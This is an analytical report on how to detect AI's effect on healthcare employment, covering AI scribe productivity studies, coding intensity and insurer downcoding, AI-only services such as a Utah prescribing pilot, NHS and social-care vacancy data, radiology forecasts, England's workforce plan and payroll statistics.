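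The work relative value unit (wRVU) is the American unit of physician output. Each billed service carries a fixed number of wRVUs that reflects its time and difficulty, so a doctor's total depends on both volume and complexity. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a simple visit of about 15 minutes, which counts for 1.30 wRVUs, and a complex one of about 45 minutes, which counts for 2.80. Doctors' contracts often include a bonus tied to their wRVUs, so many doctors have a personal financial reason to turn saved time into billable work.

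### Three estimates of extra visits

Three studies, including the five-centre study, have measured what happens to visits after clinicians get an AI scribe. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 UCSF doctors who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, between January 2023 and April 2025. Aslim and colleagues followed 1,868 doctors in a hospital network that gave them access to the scribe Abridge at different times, and compared those who had access with those still waiting.

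| Study | Who received the scribe | Extra visits per clinician per week | Change in billed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 clinicians, volunteers at four of five centres | 0.49 (1.7%) | $167 more a month at Medicare rates |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 698 doctors, all volunteers | 0.80 (2.8%) | 5.8% more relative value units |
| Aslim and colleagues | 1,868 doctors, as the network rolled it out | About 1.2 to 1.4 (five to six a month) | 15% more wRVUs, stated as 21% |

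In the five-centre study, weekly visits fell in both groups, but less among adopters (from 28.2 to 26.8) than among non-adopters (from 26.3 to 24.5). The "extra" visits reflect this smaller fall. Without the non-adopters for comparison, scribes would have appeared to reduce output.

The UCSF estimate for visits is imprecise, ranging from 0.05 to 1.56 a week. The percentages in UCSF's summary of the study suggest that about half of the extra billing came from seeing more patients and the other half from billing more units for each visit.

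Aslim and colleagues' headline figure appears to contain an error. They report a gain of about 35 wRVUs a month and call it 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of 226.8. A 21% gain would be about 48 wRVUs. They do not explain the difference in the July 2026 version, and they still planned to analyze the complete health records, so the numbers may change.

Even 15% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The doctors saw five or six more patients a month, and about three more of their visits were at level 4 or 5. Six extra visits, three at the top value of 2.80 units and three at 1.30, would add 12.3 units. That is a 5.4% gain, close to the UCSF result, but about a third of the reported 35 units. The rest of the reported gain would have to come from procedures or other services that a scribe has no obvious way of increasing. The doctors also used the scribe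 for an average of 29 notes a month, so a gain of 35 units would mean 1.2 units for each note it drafted, almost the value of an extra short visit.

The gap in visits is smaller. The largest gain appeared where everybody received the scribe, which is surprising because volunteers usually make a tool look better than it is. Perhaps doctors who volunteer to escape paperwork are not looking for more patients, but none of the three studies tested this.

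Differences in specialty and profession don't explain the gap between the two studies either. In the five-centre study, senior doctors gained 0.24 visits a week, which was not statistically significant, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained 1.94. Aslim and colleagues studied only physicians, so it is fairer to compare their result with the senior doctors' gain, and that widens the gap. Primary care made up a similar share of both samples, 29% in the hospital network and 24% in the five centres.

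The length of the studies doesn't explain much either, because the gain in the hospital network appeared within the first months. A more plausible explanation is that something else changed along with the scribe. Aslim and colleagues' method removes the effects of changes that affected the whole network in a given month, but not of changes that reached each clinic at the same time as the scribe, such as a new booking schedule. Local pay arrangements could also matter, since a doctor on a wRVU bonus gains more from an extra visit than one on a flat salary.

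I would not rely on the largest estimate until its authors have resolved the inconsistencies.

The two smaller estimates, of roughly 2% to 3% more visits, are the better guide for now. They fit clinicians' comments, such as one in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients".

### How many posts the saved time is worth

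Adopters in the five-centre study spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours. That is 2.8% of 480 minutes, so 100 clinicians would save time equal to 2.8 full-time posts, with a statistical uncertainty range of 1.9 to 3.7.

This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that an employer can pool every saved minute and that scheduled clinic hours are the whole job. American clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the auditor of the US Congress. A clinician with 40 scheduled hours would save 67 minutes a week, which is 2.0% of 57 hours.

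Clinicians also used part of the saved time for additional visits. If visits kept their usual length, the 1.7% increase would take up about eight of the 13.4 minutes. That leaves about five minutes a day, equivalent to roughly one post per 100 clinicians, and some of that time may have gone to longer conversations or an earlier finish.

The average combines groups with very different results. The percentages below compare Rotenstein and colleagues' estimates with a 480-minute day and with each group's number of visits before adoption.

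| Adopters | Record time saved, as a share of 480 minutes | Extra visits |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Senior doctors | 1.7% | 0.9%, not statistically significant |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Primary care | 5.2% | 0.5%, not statistically significant |
| Medical specialties | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 4.4% | 3.4% |

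Primary care clinicians saved almost twice the average time but added hardly any visits. They already saw 36 patients a week, more than the specialists did, and may have had no free slots. None of the five centres required adopters to book more patients, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some extra visits filled slots that happened to be open.

A clinic manager could use the saved time for more visits by adding one appointment to each day's schedule. The change would appear in the booking system before it affected visits, billing or hiring, so the number of bookable slots per clinician is a useful early indicator. It is also fairly specific, because a clinic that adds slots without adding staff has decided to use clinicians' time to increase output, although pressure from a waiting list could lead to the same decision.

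Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are the group to watch for substitution. On these figures, 100 of them would save time equal to about eight posts, and they used most of the time they saved for more visits. A growing practice could easily use the extra capacity, but one with a fixed list of patients could leave a post unfilled.

### Fuller records or more aggressive coding

Billed output can rise without any extra work. Suppose a doctor completes 100 simple visits a month, worth 130 wRVUs. If more detailed notes justify billing ten of them as complex visits, the total rises 11.5% to 145, even though the doctor has seen the same patients for the same number of minutes.

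Hospitals and insurers agree that billing has shifted towards higher levels, which they call rising coding intensity, but they disagree about why. Hospitals argue that doctors used to bill too little. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief* that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions or understate how hard a decision was. They cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with an AI scribe. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that patients are older and sicker, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that the coding rules have changed.

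*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the data company Trilliant Health, examined claims from six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. The company attributes the rise mainly to fuller documentation. But the analysis is weak evidence for either side because it has no comparison group, most of the period came before scribes were common, and a 2021 rule change altered how doctors choose a level.

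The insurers' best evidence comes from hospital admissions. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analysed claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026). Between spring 2022 and early 2025, the share of maternity admissions coded with anaemia after blood loss rose from 6.8% to 9.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 1.0% to 1.1%. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, anaemia coding rose from 4.0% to 12.3%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an especially steep rise and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

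Better record-keeping does not easily explain that audit's findings, but the audit covers only one hospital system. The wider pattern is more ambiguous. The fast-growing hospitals started well below the others' 7.9%, so part of their rise may have been catching up. Doctors can also treat mild anaemia without a transfusion. Most importantly for the question of AI, Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used which software, and inferred its role from the timing. Emerson (2026) reports in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* that a later Blue Cross study estimated the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025.

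More detailed notes are not always more accurate. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Some notes of telephone consultations recorded patients' statements as physical examination findings. This error should matter less for American billing than it once would have, because the 2021 rules put less weight on examinations, but an invented or misplaced diagnosis could still raise a visit's billing level.

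Aslim and colleagues argue that the additional complex visits reflect care that doctors really delivered, but they do not test this interpretation. The hospital network they studied keeps visit recordings for only 30 days, which limits an auditor's ability to compare them with bills, as Trilliant Health suggests. GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings at all.

The controlled studies suggest that scribes alone have a modest effect on billing. At UCSF, billing per visit rose by about 3%. In the five-centre study, revenue rose by $167 per clinician per month, including revenue from extra visits. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a much larger gain of $1,004 at one health system, but the figure comes from a report that the scribe vendor Suki distributes. Some hospitals may now be pushing harder for higher billing. A research director quoted in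 Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* described a hospital executive who had first praised scribes for bringing joy back to medicine and now wanted "coding uplift" from them.

### How insurers responded

Some insurers have begun to pay less for high-level visits. In October 2025 Cigna started automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. Others compare each doctor's billing with that of similar doctors and pay the outliers less. Advisory Board puts the average difference at about $50 a visit.

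Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and told it to stop automatic downcoding, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Indiana's 2026 legislation bars insurers from using AI alone to downcode a claim.

Holmgren and colleagues found no rise in denied claims among doctors with scribes, but this doesn't show that insurers accepted the higher billing. Their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began, and denied claims don't include level 4 visits that an insurer pays as level 3.

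Billing is therefore a poor measure of productivity. A doctor's wRVUs can rise because the notes improved or because the coding became more aggressive. They can also fall with no change in the work. Participants in a Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop proposed assigning fewer units to services that AI makes quicker. A manager who tracked only wRVUs would then think doctors became more productive when the scribe arrived and less productive when the units changed, even if they saw the same number of patients throughout.

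Counting completed visits per scheduled hour avoids most of these problems. Units per visit are still worth recording separately, as a sign of changes in coding. Dai and colleagues note that the incentive to code upwards is probably weaker in systems where payment depends less on the recorded complexity of each visit, such as English general practice. Activity data from these systems should therefore be easier to interpret.

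Visit counts miss many workers. Hospitals do not normally bill separately for the work of ward nurses, and a social worker's assessment generates no wRVUs. Visit counts also miss the coders who turn notes into claims, whose jobs are more exposed to AI than doctors' jobs. GAO says that newer coding tools could make human coders faster or replace them entirely. It cites a software developer's report that emergency departments in a five-hospital system cut their annual coding costs by more than $1 million. For coders, the better measure is claims processed per paid hour.

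### Services with no clinician

Patients now receive some services without a clinician doing the central task. Counting these services is a more direct way to find substitution than inferring it from output.

Since 2021, American billing has had a code, 92229, for a retinal photograph that software reads on the spot for diabetic eye disease. The neighbouring code, 92228, covers a photograph that a doctor reads remotely. The software's reading carries no wRVUs, the usual measure of productivity, because no clinician does the work. A clinic that switched from 92228 to 92229 would therefore appear less productive while delivering the same number of tests.

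Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI readings of diabetic eye disease by mid-2023 (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, 2023), although nearly 30 million people in the country have a diabetes diagnosis. That count is more than three years old, and use has probably grown since.

If software were replacing eye doctors, billing records would show software readings rising and doctors' readings falling for the same group of patients. If both rose, the software would be adding care. Growing use of the software's billing code would not by itself prove substitution, because many people with diabetes miss their recommended eye checks, and a family clinic with a camera may be testing patients whom no specialist would have seen.

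Utah already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

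Doctors' involvement declines in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In the first two stages, the physician's work grows with the number of patients, so the AI saves at most the difference in time between a visit and a review. In the third stage, the work could stop growing with the number of patients. If a check takes two minutes and the weekly sample is 20 prescriptions (both invented figures), the physician spends 40 minutes a week whether the software issues 100 prescriptions or 1,000.

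The most informative number from the pilot would be prescriptions issued per physician check, which will stay at one until the 500th patient and could then rise quickly. A jump would show that software was doing the prescribing, but not that any dermatologist or family doctor had lost work, since some of these patients would otherwise have bought a cream from a pharmacy or done nothing. Researchers could look for lost work by comparing acne visits per resident in Utah and neighbouring states. In visit records alone, the software's work would appear only as missing appointments, but pharmacies record each prescription they fill, so researchers could count acne prescriptions that have no matching visit.

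## Job vacancies and hiring plans

Job adverts are often the first public sign that an employer wants fewer staff, and they include job titles, which billing records mostly lack. But the total number of vacancies also depends on how long recruitment takes and how employers set their budgets, so the mix of jobs advertised, or vacancy composition, is a better guide to AI substitution.

### Four ways to count a vacancy

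In the United States, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) collects monthly data from about 21,000 workplaces on how many posts they had open on the last business day of the month. A post counts if the work could start within 30 days and the employer is recruiting from outside. JOLTS also counts hires, quits and layoffs, which helps to show why openings changed. But like the official payroll figures, it classifies jobs by the employer's industry, not by occupation.

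Companies such as Lightcast collect adverts from job boards and employers' websites, and use software to label each one by occupation, skills and seniority. These data are detailed and available within days, but the number of adverts is an imprecise measure of the number of vacancies. One advert may cover ten posts, an agency may repeat a hospital's advert, and some employers leave adverts up permanently. Small care providers often recruit by word of mouth and may not advertise.

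NHS England's *Definition of Vacancies and Vacancy Rates* defines vacancies as the number of posts a trust has funded minus its permanent and fixed-term staff, both in full-time equivalents. A trust with 1,000 funded nursing posts and 940 nurses has 60 vacancies, whether it is advertising all of them or none. An agency nurse covering one of these posts does not reduce the count. If the trust deletes 40 of the funded posts, its vacancies fall to 20 even if it hires no one.

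Skills for Care, the workforce body for adult social care in England, collects staff records directly from employers. Its data set covers more than 760,000 people at over 21,000 locations, according to Nursing in Practice's *Adult social care vacancies fall to decade low*. That is less than half the sector's 1.59 million filled posts, so Skills for Care estimates the rest. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) put participation among independent providers at around 50%. If the providers that take part are better managed and quicker to buy software than those that don't, the data could exaggerate any effect of AI on the sector.

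Skills for Care also publishes monthly figures, which come out faster than its annual ones but are less comprehensive, and the two can differ. The monthly vacancy rate for independent providers was 6.7% in both May and November 2025, according to The King's Fund's *Social care 360*, while the annual rate for the whole sector was 6.2% in 2025/26. In July 2026, Skills for Care asked the regulator to assess the monthly series (*Request for an assessment*, 2026).

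### Why the total can fall without any loss of demand

In a steady state, the number of open posts follows a simple rule:

vacancies = hires per month × months to fill each post

A hospital group that hires 100 people a month and takes three months to fill each post has 300 vacancies at any time. If it cuts recruitment time to two months, it has 200. Its vacancies have fallen by a third, but its demand for staff hasn't changed because it still hires 100 people a month. The same 200 vacancies could also come from 50 hires a month at four months each, in which case demand would have halved.

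AI could shorten the time to fill a post by helping recruiters sort applications. Vacancies would then fall because of AI, even if it were not doing any care worker's job.

Adult social care gives a rough real example. The Care Home Environment's *New report shows adult social care’s £77.8bn contribution* reports that staff turnover among independent providers was 24.7% in 2024/25 and that filled posts grew by 3.4%. If that turnover applied to the whole sector, providers hired about 439,000 people that year, 387,000 to replace leavers and 52,000 for new posts. In 2025/26 filled posts grew by only 22,000. With the same turnover, providers would have hired about 415,000 people, 5.5% fewer. Vacancies fell by 10.5%, so slower growth would account for about half of the fall and filling posts slightly faster for the rest. On these estimates, posts took a little under three months to fill on average.

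Vacancies also vary with the time of year, so NHS England recommends comparing the same period in different years. NHS Providers reports that medical vacancies in the NHS fell by 28.7% in one quarter, to 7,250 in September 2025. Newly qualified doctors start work in August, which probably explains most of the drop. Over the year to September 2025, the medical vacancy rate fell only from 4.9% to 4.4%.

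Changes in data collection can also look like changes in hiring. According to NHS England's *Data sources*, trusts moved to a new version of the NHS Jobs website between December 2021 and October 2022. The recorded volume of adverts fell because the new service could report only those that trusts published on it directly, not those that came through other recruitment software. A researcher who used the raw series to study the effect of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, would find a sharp fall in advertised posts just before its release. According to NHS England's *Data quality*, the first publication in the vacancy series counted adverts, while later ones count the full-time equivalent posts in them.

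### Measuring the mix of adverts

Three measures of composition are useful for detecting substitution, and a researcher can calculate all of them from scraped adverts.

The exposed-to-clinical ratio is the number of new adverts for jobs that software can largely do, divided by the number for clinical jobs. In American health care, the exposed group would include medical scribes, coders, appointment schedulers and utilization reviewers, who check whether a treatment meets an insurer's conditions for payment. If a hospital group publishes 400 clinical adverts and 40 exposed ones in a year, the ratio is 10 per 100. If it publishes 400 and 20 two years later, the ratio has halved to 5. Counting new adverts instead of open ones removes most of the effect of how quickly jobs are filled.

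The entry-level share is the proportion of an occupation's job adverts that accept people with little or no experience. It matters because employers who need fewer people often keep their existing staff and stop hiring beginners, and because beginners tend to get the routine tasks. The share has to be calculated separately for each occupation. Otherwise it would fall when a hospital hired more surgeons and fewer receptionists, even if neither job had become less open to beginners.

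The AI-skill share is the proportion of job adverts that mention AI tools or skills. A rise shows that employers are adopting AI, but it is weak evidence of whether they need fewer people. For example, an advert for a clinical coder who can check codes suggested by software is evidence that the job is changing. Jobs that employers stop advertising can be detected only by measuring the fall in the number of adverts.

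The exposed-to-clinical ratio can fall without any AI, because hospitals under financial pressure often protect clinical posts and cut office staff. Adding a second comparison group of support staff whose work is mostly physical, such as porters and cleaners, helps account for this.

| Cause | New adverts for scribes, coders and schedulers | New adverts for clinical posts | New adverts for porters and cleaners |
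|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitution in office work | Fall | Steady or rising | Steady |
| Budget cut | Fall | Steady or falling | Fall |
| Outsourcing of office work | Fall at the hospital, rise at the contractor | Steady | Steady |
| Faster recruitment | Steady, though fewer are open at once | Steady, though fewer are open at once | Steady, though fewer are open at once |

Substitution would produce the pattern in the first row, and the evidence would be stronger if that pattern appeared at employers that had bought the software but not at similar employers that hadn't. The entry-level share of vacancies in the exposed jobs should also fall, at least at first. Mentions of AI skills should rise in the remaining adverts, because somebody has to check the software's output.

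Outsourcing is the hardest of the other causes to rule out. A hospital that outsources its coding to a specialist company stops advertising for coders, and the company may advertise for them in another state or country. Counting adverts for an occupation across all employers partly solves this. It would also capture jobs like those of Wisconsin's remote scribes, if an outside company employed them, because the hospital would never have advertised those jobs itself. Job titles also change (a "medical scribe" may become a "documentation specialist"), so researchers need to group adverts by the tasks they describe.

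### What the adverts show so far

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) analyses more than a billion job adverts collected by Lightcast. Adverts for AI roles made up 0.90% of health adverts worldwide in 2025, the lowest share of any sector studied. They grew by 49.5% that year, while all health adverts grew by 7.5%. The growth rates imply that the share was about 0.65% in 2024 and 0.48% in 2023, so it nearly doubled in two years.

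PwC classes 89% of these jobs as user roles, which involve using AI rather than building it. It also found that the mix of skills in adverts changed least in health between 2019 and 2025, with a score of 1.5 compared with 5.5 in technology, media and telecoms.

PwC's figures are weak evidence of adoption and almost no evidence about substitution. A hospital can give every doctor an AI scribe without mentioning it in a job advert. PwC's health sector also combines hospitals, dental practices, nursing homes and social work, with no breakdown by occupation, so adverts for human scribes could have collapsed despite the 7.5% growth. The figures therefore can't provide the exposed-to-clinical ratio, the measure that would matter most.

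New graduates were shut out of a third of entry-level NHS nursing jobs in England in July 2026, according to the Royal College of Nursing's *Nurses ‘stacking shelves’* (2026). AI is an unlikely cause. A simpler explanation is that trusts can ask for experience because they have fewer posts to fill. The NHS nursing vacancy rate had already fallen from 7.5% to 6% in the year to September 2025, as NHS Providers reports. A fall in the entry-level share of jobs for medical coders or secretaries would more strongly suggest AI, especially if the same trusts were still hiring new nurses.

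Timing is another problem for any study of job adverts, because adverts in AI-exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT was released. Generally weak hiring can also look like an AI effect in health care. UK employers had 702,000 vacancies in June to August 2026, the lowest number outside the pandemic since 2014 (Gentle, 2026, *UK vacancies fall to lowest non-pandemic level since 2014*).

### Social care's lowest vacancy rate in a decade

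Adult social care in England had a vacancy rate of 6.2% in 2025/26, the lowest since 2015/16, or about 96,000 vacant posts on any given day. Filled posts rose by 1.4%, the slowest growth in four years, according to National Health Executive's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to decade low but challenges persist*. Migration explains these figures much better than software taking over some of the work, though that would also be expected to reduce vacancies and slow growth.

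The vacancy rate peaked at over 10% in 2021/22. In February 2022 the government allowed employers to recruit care workers from abroad. The King's Fund says that between March 2022 and March 2024 about 185,000 people started direct care roles after arriving in the UK. Another 50,000 followed in 2024/25. By then the vacancy rate had fallen to 7.0%, as employers hired people to fill their empty posts.

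In 2025/26, filled posts rose by 22,000 even though direct overseas recruitment fell to 30,000 and the number of posts held by British workers fell by 40,000. The number held by workers of other nationalities must therefore have risen by about 62,000, roughly twice the number who came directly from abroad. Many of the other workers who filled these posts were probably already living in the UK.

Economic conditions may also have reduced social care vacancies. The King's Fund notes that these vacancies tend to rise when unemployment falls, which suggests that many people prefer other work when they can get it. With vacancies scarce across the economy, care providers would find it easier to recruit. Some may also have created fewer posts because they couldn't afford them. Employers' National Insurance contributions went up in April 2025, and The King's Fund thinks providers held back pay rises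 to absorb the cost.

The jobs with the most vacancies are also hard to replace with software. In 2024/25 the vacancy rate was 8.5% for care workers and 9.7% across home care. It was 3.4% for managerial jobs, which involve much more paperwork, though it was 11.4% for registered managers, who are legally responsible for a service. If AI were causing the fall in the vacancy rate, adverts for rota planners and administrators should drop first, but the headline rate doesn't show these jobs separately.

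The headline vacancy rate also evidently leaves out some filled posts, perhaps those of bank and agency workers, who cover shifts without being regular employees. A rate of 6.2% with 96,000 vacancies implies a base of about 1.55 million posts, but there were 1.59 million filled posts and 1.69 million posts in total, which would give a rate of 5.7%. A year earlier, the published rate was 7.0%, but 111,000 vacancies among 1.71 million posts would have been 6.5%.

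A provider could respond to new AI software by cutting its agency shifts first. A vacancy rate that excludes agency workers would not show that change, and it would rise slightly if the provider moved permanent staff into agency work.

Skills for Care also appears to have revised its 2024/25 figure. A 10.5% fall to 96,000 implies about 107,000 vacancies that year, not the 111,000 first published. The revision of about 4,000 is more than a third of the apparent annual fall of 11,000, so small changes in these figures are weak evidence until the next annual report.

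*Social care's improving workforce figures mask a growing concern*, a response from Care England, which represents independent providers, warns that the headline figures hide how fragile the sector's staffing is. Care England has an interest in arguing for more money, but the fall in both British workers and overseas recruits supports its warning. If recruitment dries up, the vacancy rate will probably rise again, and that rise would be as weak an indicator of AI's effects as the recent fall.

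### When funded posts disappear

The NHS vacancy rate was 6.7% (100,326 posts) in June 2026, down from 7.1% (105,602 posts) a year before, according to NHS England's *NHS Vacancy Statistics*. The NHS counts vacancies as funded posts minus staff, so the fall may mean that trusts filled about 5,300 empty posts or that they cut them.

Total staff numbers fell by 0.3% over the same year, or about 4,000 full-time equivalents, but it is unclear whether the number of funded posts also fell. Adding the falls in staff and vacancies would imply a loss of about 9,000 funded posts, which would mean trusts had decided they could manage, or would have to manage, with a smaller workforce. However, the two series cover different organisations, and NHS England warns that they are difficult to link. The published vacancy rates are rounded to one decimal place, so they are consistent with anything from a fall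 of 12,000 funded posts to a rise of 32,000.

The number of funded posts would be a better indicator than the vacancy rate. A trust that expects software to do the work of ten medical secretaries will remove ten posts from its budget, possibly long before the last secretary leaves. Trusts already report the number of funded posts because NHS England needs it to calculate vacancies. A breakdown by job would show where employers had permanently cut planned staffing rather than frozen hiring, which would leave the funded posts in place and push vacancies up.

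### Radiologists: a test of false alarms

Radiology is an example of predicting job losses from what a machine can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read images better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiology looked like an ideal case because the images were digital, the task was pattern recognition, and AI could learn from large archives of past scans.

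American hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for *Works in Progress* that training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. The Mayo Clinic had increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to more than 400, according to a *New York Times* report from May 2025.

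From 2016 to 2025, an indicator based on exposure to AI would have wrongly warned of substitution, while one based on adverts, training places and pay would have correctly given no warning. Pay helps to interpret vacancies, because high vacancies could also mean that employers had stopped trying to fill posts. Rising pay and rising staff numbers together make that unlikely and suggest that demand was growing faster than supply.

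The forecast failed for two main reasons. First, reading images is only part of the job. It took 36% of radiologists' time in a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. Second, hospitals order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper, so the volume of care rose as the time for each scan fell.

However, the record to 2025 doesn't rule out that AI has replaced some radiologists' work, or that it will in future. High demand can hide substitution, because a department that would have needed twelve radiologists without AI may have advertised for ten. In the Swedish mammography trial, software reduced screen readings by 44%, but a change like that would barely affect a total for all radiologists. It is more likely to show in a comparison of adverts for breast-screening readers between programmes that have adopted the software and those that still use two readers.

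Forecasts can also affect vacancies. A medical student who believes that radiologists have no future may choose another specialty. If enough students do so, a forecast of too many radiologists can contribute to a shortage some years later, which raises vacancies and pay.

### England's workforce plan

Hiring plans cover a longer period than job adverts. Training takes three years for a nurse and up to 15 for a consultant (a senior hospital doctor), according to The King's Fund's *Securing the NHS workforce for the future*. A government that expects AI to reduce the need for staff therefore has to cut university places years before hospital wards need fewer people. England's forthcoming 10-year NHS workforce plan is the clearest example of a health system planning on this basis.

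The previous government's 2023 plan aimed for a 60% increase in NHS headcount by 2037, which the current government rejected as unworkable. The current government's 10-year health plan, published in July 2025, promised fewer staff by 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected, as Pulse's *Refreshed NHS workforce plan to include ‘fewer staff than projected’* reports. The 10-year plan also promised to make AI a "trusted assistant" to every doctor and nurse.

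In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on a draft of the new NHS workforce plan. According to Pulse's *‘Refreshed’ NHS workforce plan delayed again due to ‘potential political change’*, the draft argued that treating more patients in local clinics or at home, and using technology better, would mean the NHS needed far less staff growth than the 2023 plan set out. The Royal College of Nursing's *NHS workforce plan ‘must be paused’* (2026) reports that the new proposals would add 50,000 nurses, whereas the 2023 plan would have added 170,000 to 190,000 over a decade.

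The NHS would no longer create 120,000 to 140,000 of the nursing jobs implied by the 2023 targets. Nobody would be dismissed, so the change would not show up in layoff notices or as a fall in headcount. It is unknown how much of the change depends on AI. The government also wants to move care out of hospitals and to cut the share of new recruits from abroad to under 10% by 2035. It might well have rejected the 2023 targets because of cost alone.

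Six organisations, including the Royal College of Nursing, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine and the British Medical Association (BMA), wrote to the health secretary in June 2026 asking for a pause. They argued that the NHS workforce plan risked overstating what AI would save in the near term. In *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026), the BMA objected partly on practical grounds, because some NHS organisations still struggle with decades-old technology. It also pointed out that some fully qualified GPs were already unemployed or short of work. This matters when reading the vacancy data, because a shortage of funded posts can leave doctors without jobs while patients wait.

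These organisations represent staff and would be expected to oppose a plan for fewer of them. But The Health Foundation, an independent charity, reaches a similar view of the numbers in *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026). The government wants NHS productivity to grow by 2% a year for three years. It grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1996/97 and 2018/19, and a panel of experts expected 0.7% a year over the next five years. Some of the 2% could come from recovering productivity lost in the pandemic, but The Health Foundation doubts this would last.

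If productivity means care delivered per worker, growth of 2% a year would raise it by 6.1% over three years, while growth of 0.7% a year would raise it by 2.1%. At the lower rate, the NHS would need 3.9% more staff to deliver the same care, or about 54,000 full-time equivalents based on its June 2026 workforce. That is more than the 50,000 nurses the draft would add in ten years.

Staff may not use the time saved by AI in the way planners want. The Health Foundation asked clinical staff what they would do with a spare hour. The most common answer was patient care or other direct clinical work, but only 27% gave it, and 17% said they would cut their overtime. When asked about three spare hours, 48% chose improving the quality of services, the most common answer. Hypothetical questions are a poor guide to behaviour, but these answers are consistent with the small rise in visits among doctors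 who use AI scribes.

The government first promised the plan for summer 2025, then for spring 2026. In July 2026 the health secretary, James Murray, told MPs that the work was "largely done" but would not commit to a date. By 3 December it was due in the new year, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026). Until it is published, the leaked draft is evidence of what officials were considering, and the government may change the numbers.

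A plan like this can reduce jobs whether or not the software works. If universities train fewer nurses because planners expect AI to save time, there will be fewer nurses in the 2030s even if it doesn't. The employment figures would look the same as if AI had successfully replaced those nurses. Sarah Woolnough, chief executive of The King's Fund, called the approach "a large bet on technology" and warned that losing it could mean an even larger staffing crisis.

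The published plan will be most useful as an indicator if it gives separate staff numbers for each occupation and states how much of the reduction it expects from technology. For instance, an assumption that AI will save every ward nurse 30 minutes a shift would be easy to compare with audit logs from the first wards to use it, while a single productivity figure for the whole NHS would be almost impossible to check this way.

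## Payroll and official employment statistics

Payrolls and official statistics count the staff employers have, unlike vacancies and workforce plans, which describe the staff they want. These counts usually change later than job adverts, but they cover far more workers, and some now come out within weeks and break the figures down by occupation and age.

### Who counts the workers

The monthly US jobs figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey that asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. The Bureau sorts jobs by the main activity at the workplace, as Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) explains, so someone who types up a hospital's notes for an outside company does not count as a health care worker.

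The Current Population Survey collects data from about 60,000 households each month instead of from employers. It records each worker's occupation and usual hours, and some workers' pay. It counts a nurse with jobs at two hospitals once, while the employer survey counts the nurse twice. Its main weakness is its small sample, which covers roughly one American household in 2,200. It would include only about 20 of the country's 42,000 medical transcriptionists, so two or three more or fewer by chance would look like a change of over 10%.

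Payroll companies have a third kind of record. ADP, the largest in the United States, processes pay for more than 26 million workers, about one in six. Its data are timely and detailed, but they cover only employers that use ADP.

| Source | What it counts | Occupations | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey | Jobs, by industry of the workplace | None | Monthly, within days, then revised |
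| Current Population Survey | People, by their own occupation | About 470 in research use | Monthly, within weeks |
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Almost all jobs, from tax records | None | Quarterly |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Jobs, by occupation | Over 800 | Yearly |
| ADP payroll records | Workers at client firms | Over 730 | Monthly, with little delay |

### Care jobs at the end of 2026

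American health care added only 17,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding almost 42,000 in October, according to *Healthcare job growth slows amid sluggish economy* (Vaidya, 2026). The average for the two months was about 29,500, almost the same as the monthly average of about 30,000 over the past year.

Job growth has slowed somewhat in the wider total, which also includes social assistance. In November the total was 470,500 jobs (2.0%) higher than a year earlier. It grew by an average of about 39,200 jobs a month over the year, but by only 28,800 a month over the latest three months, according to Wolf Street's figures. This drop of about a quarter may shrink or grow when the Bureau revises the latest months.

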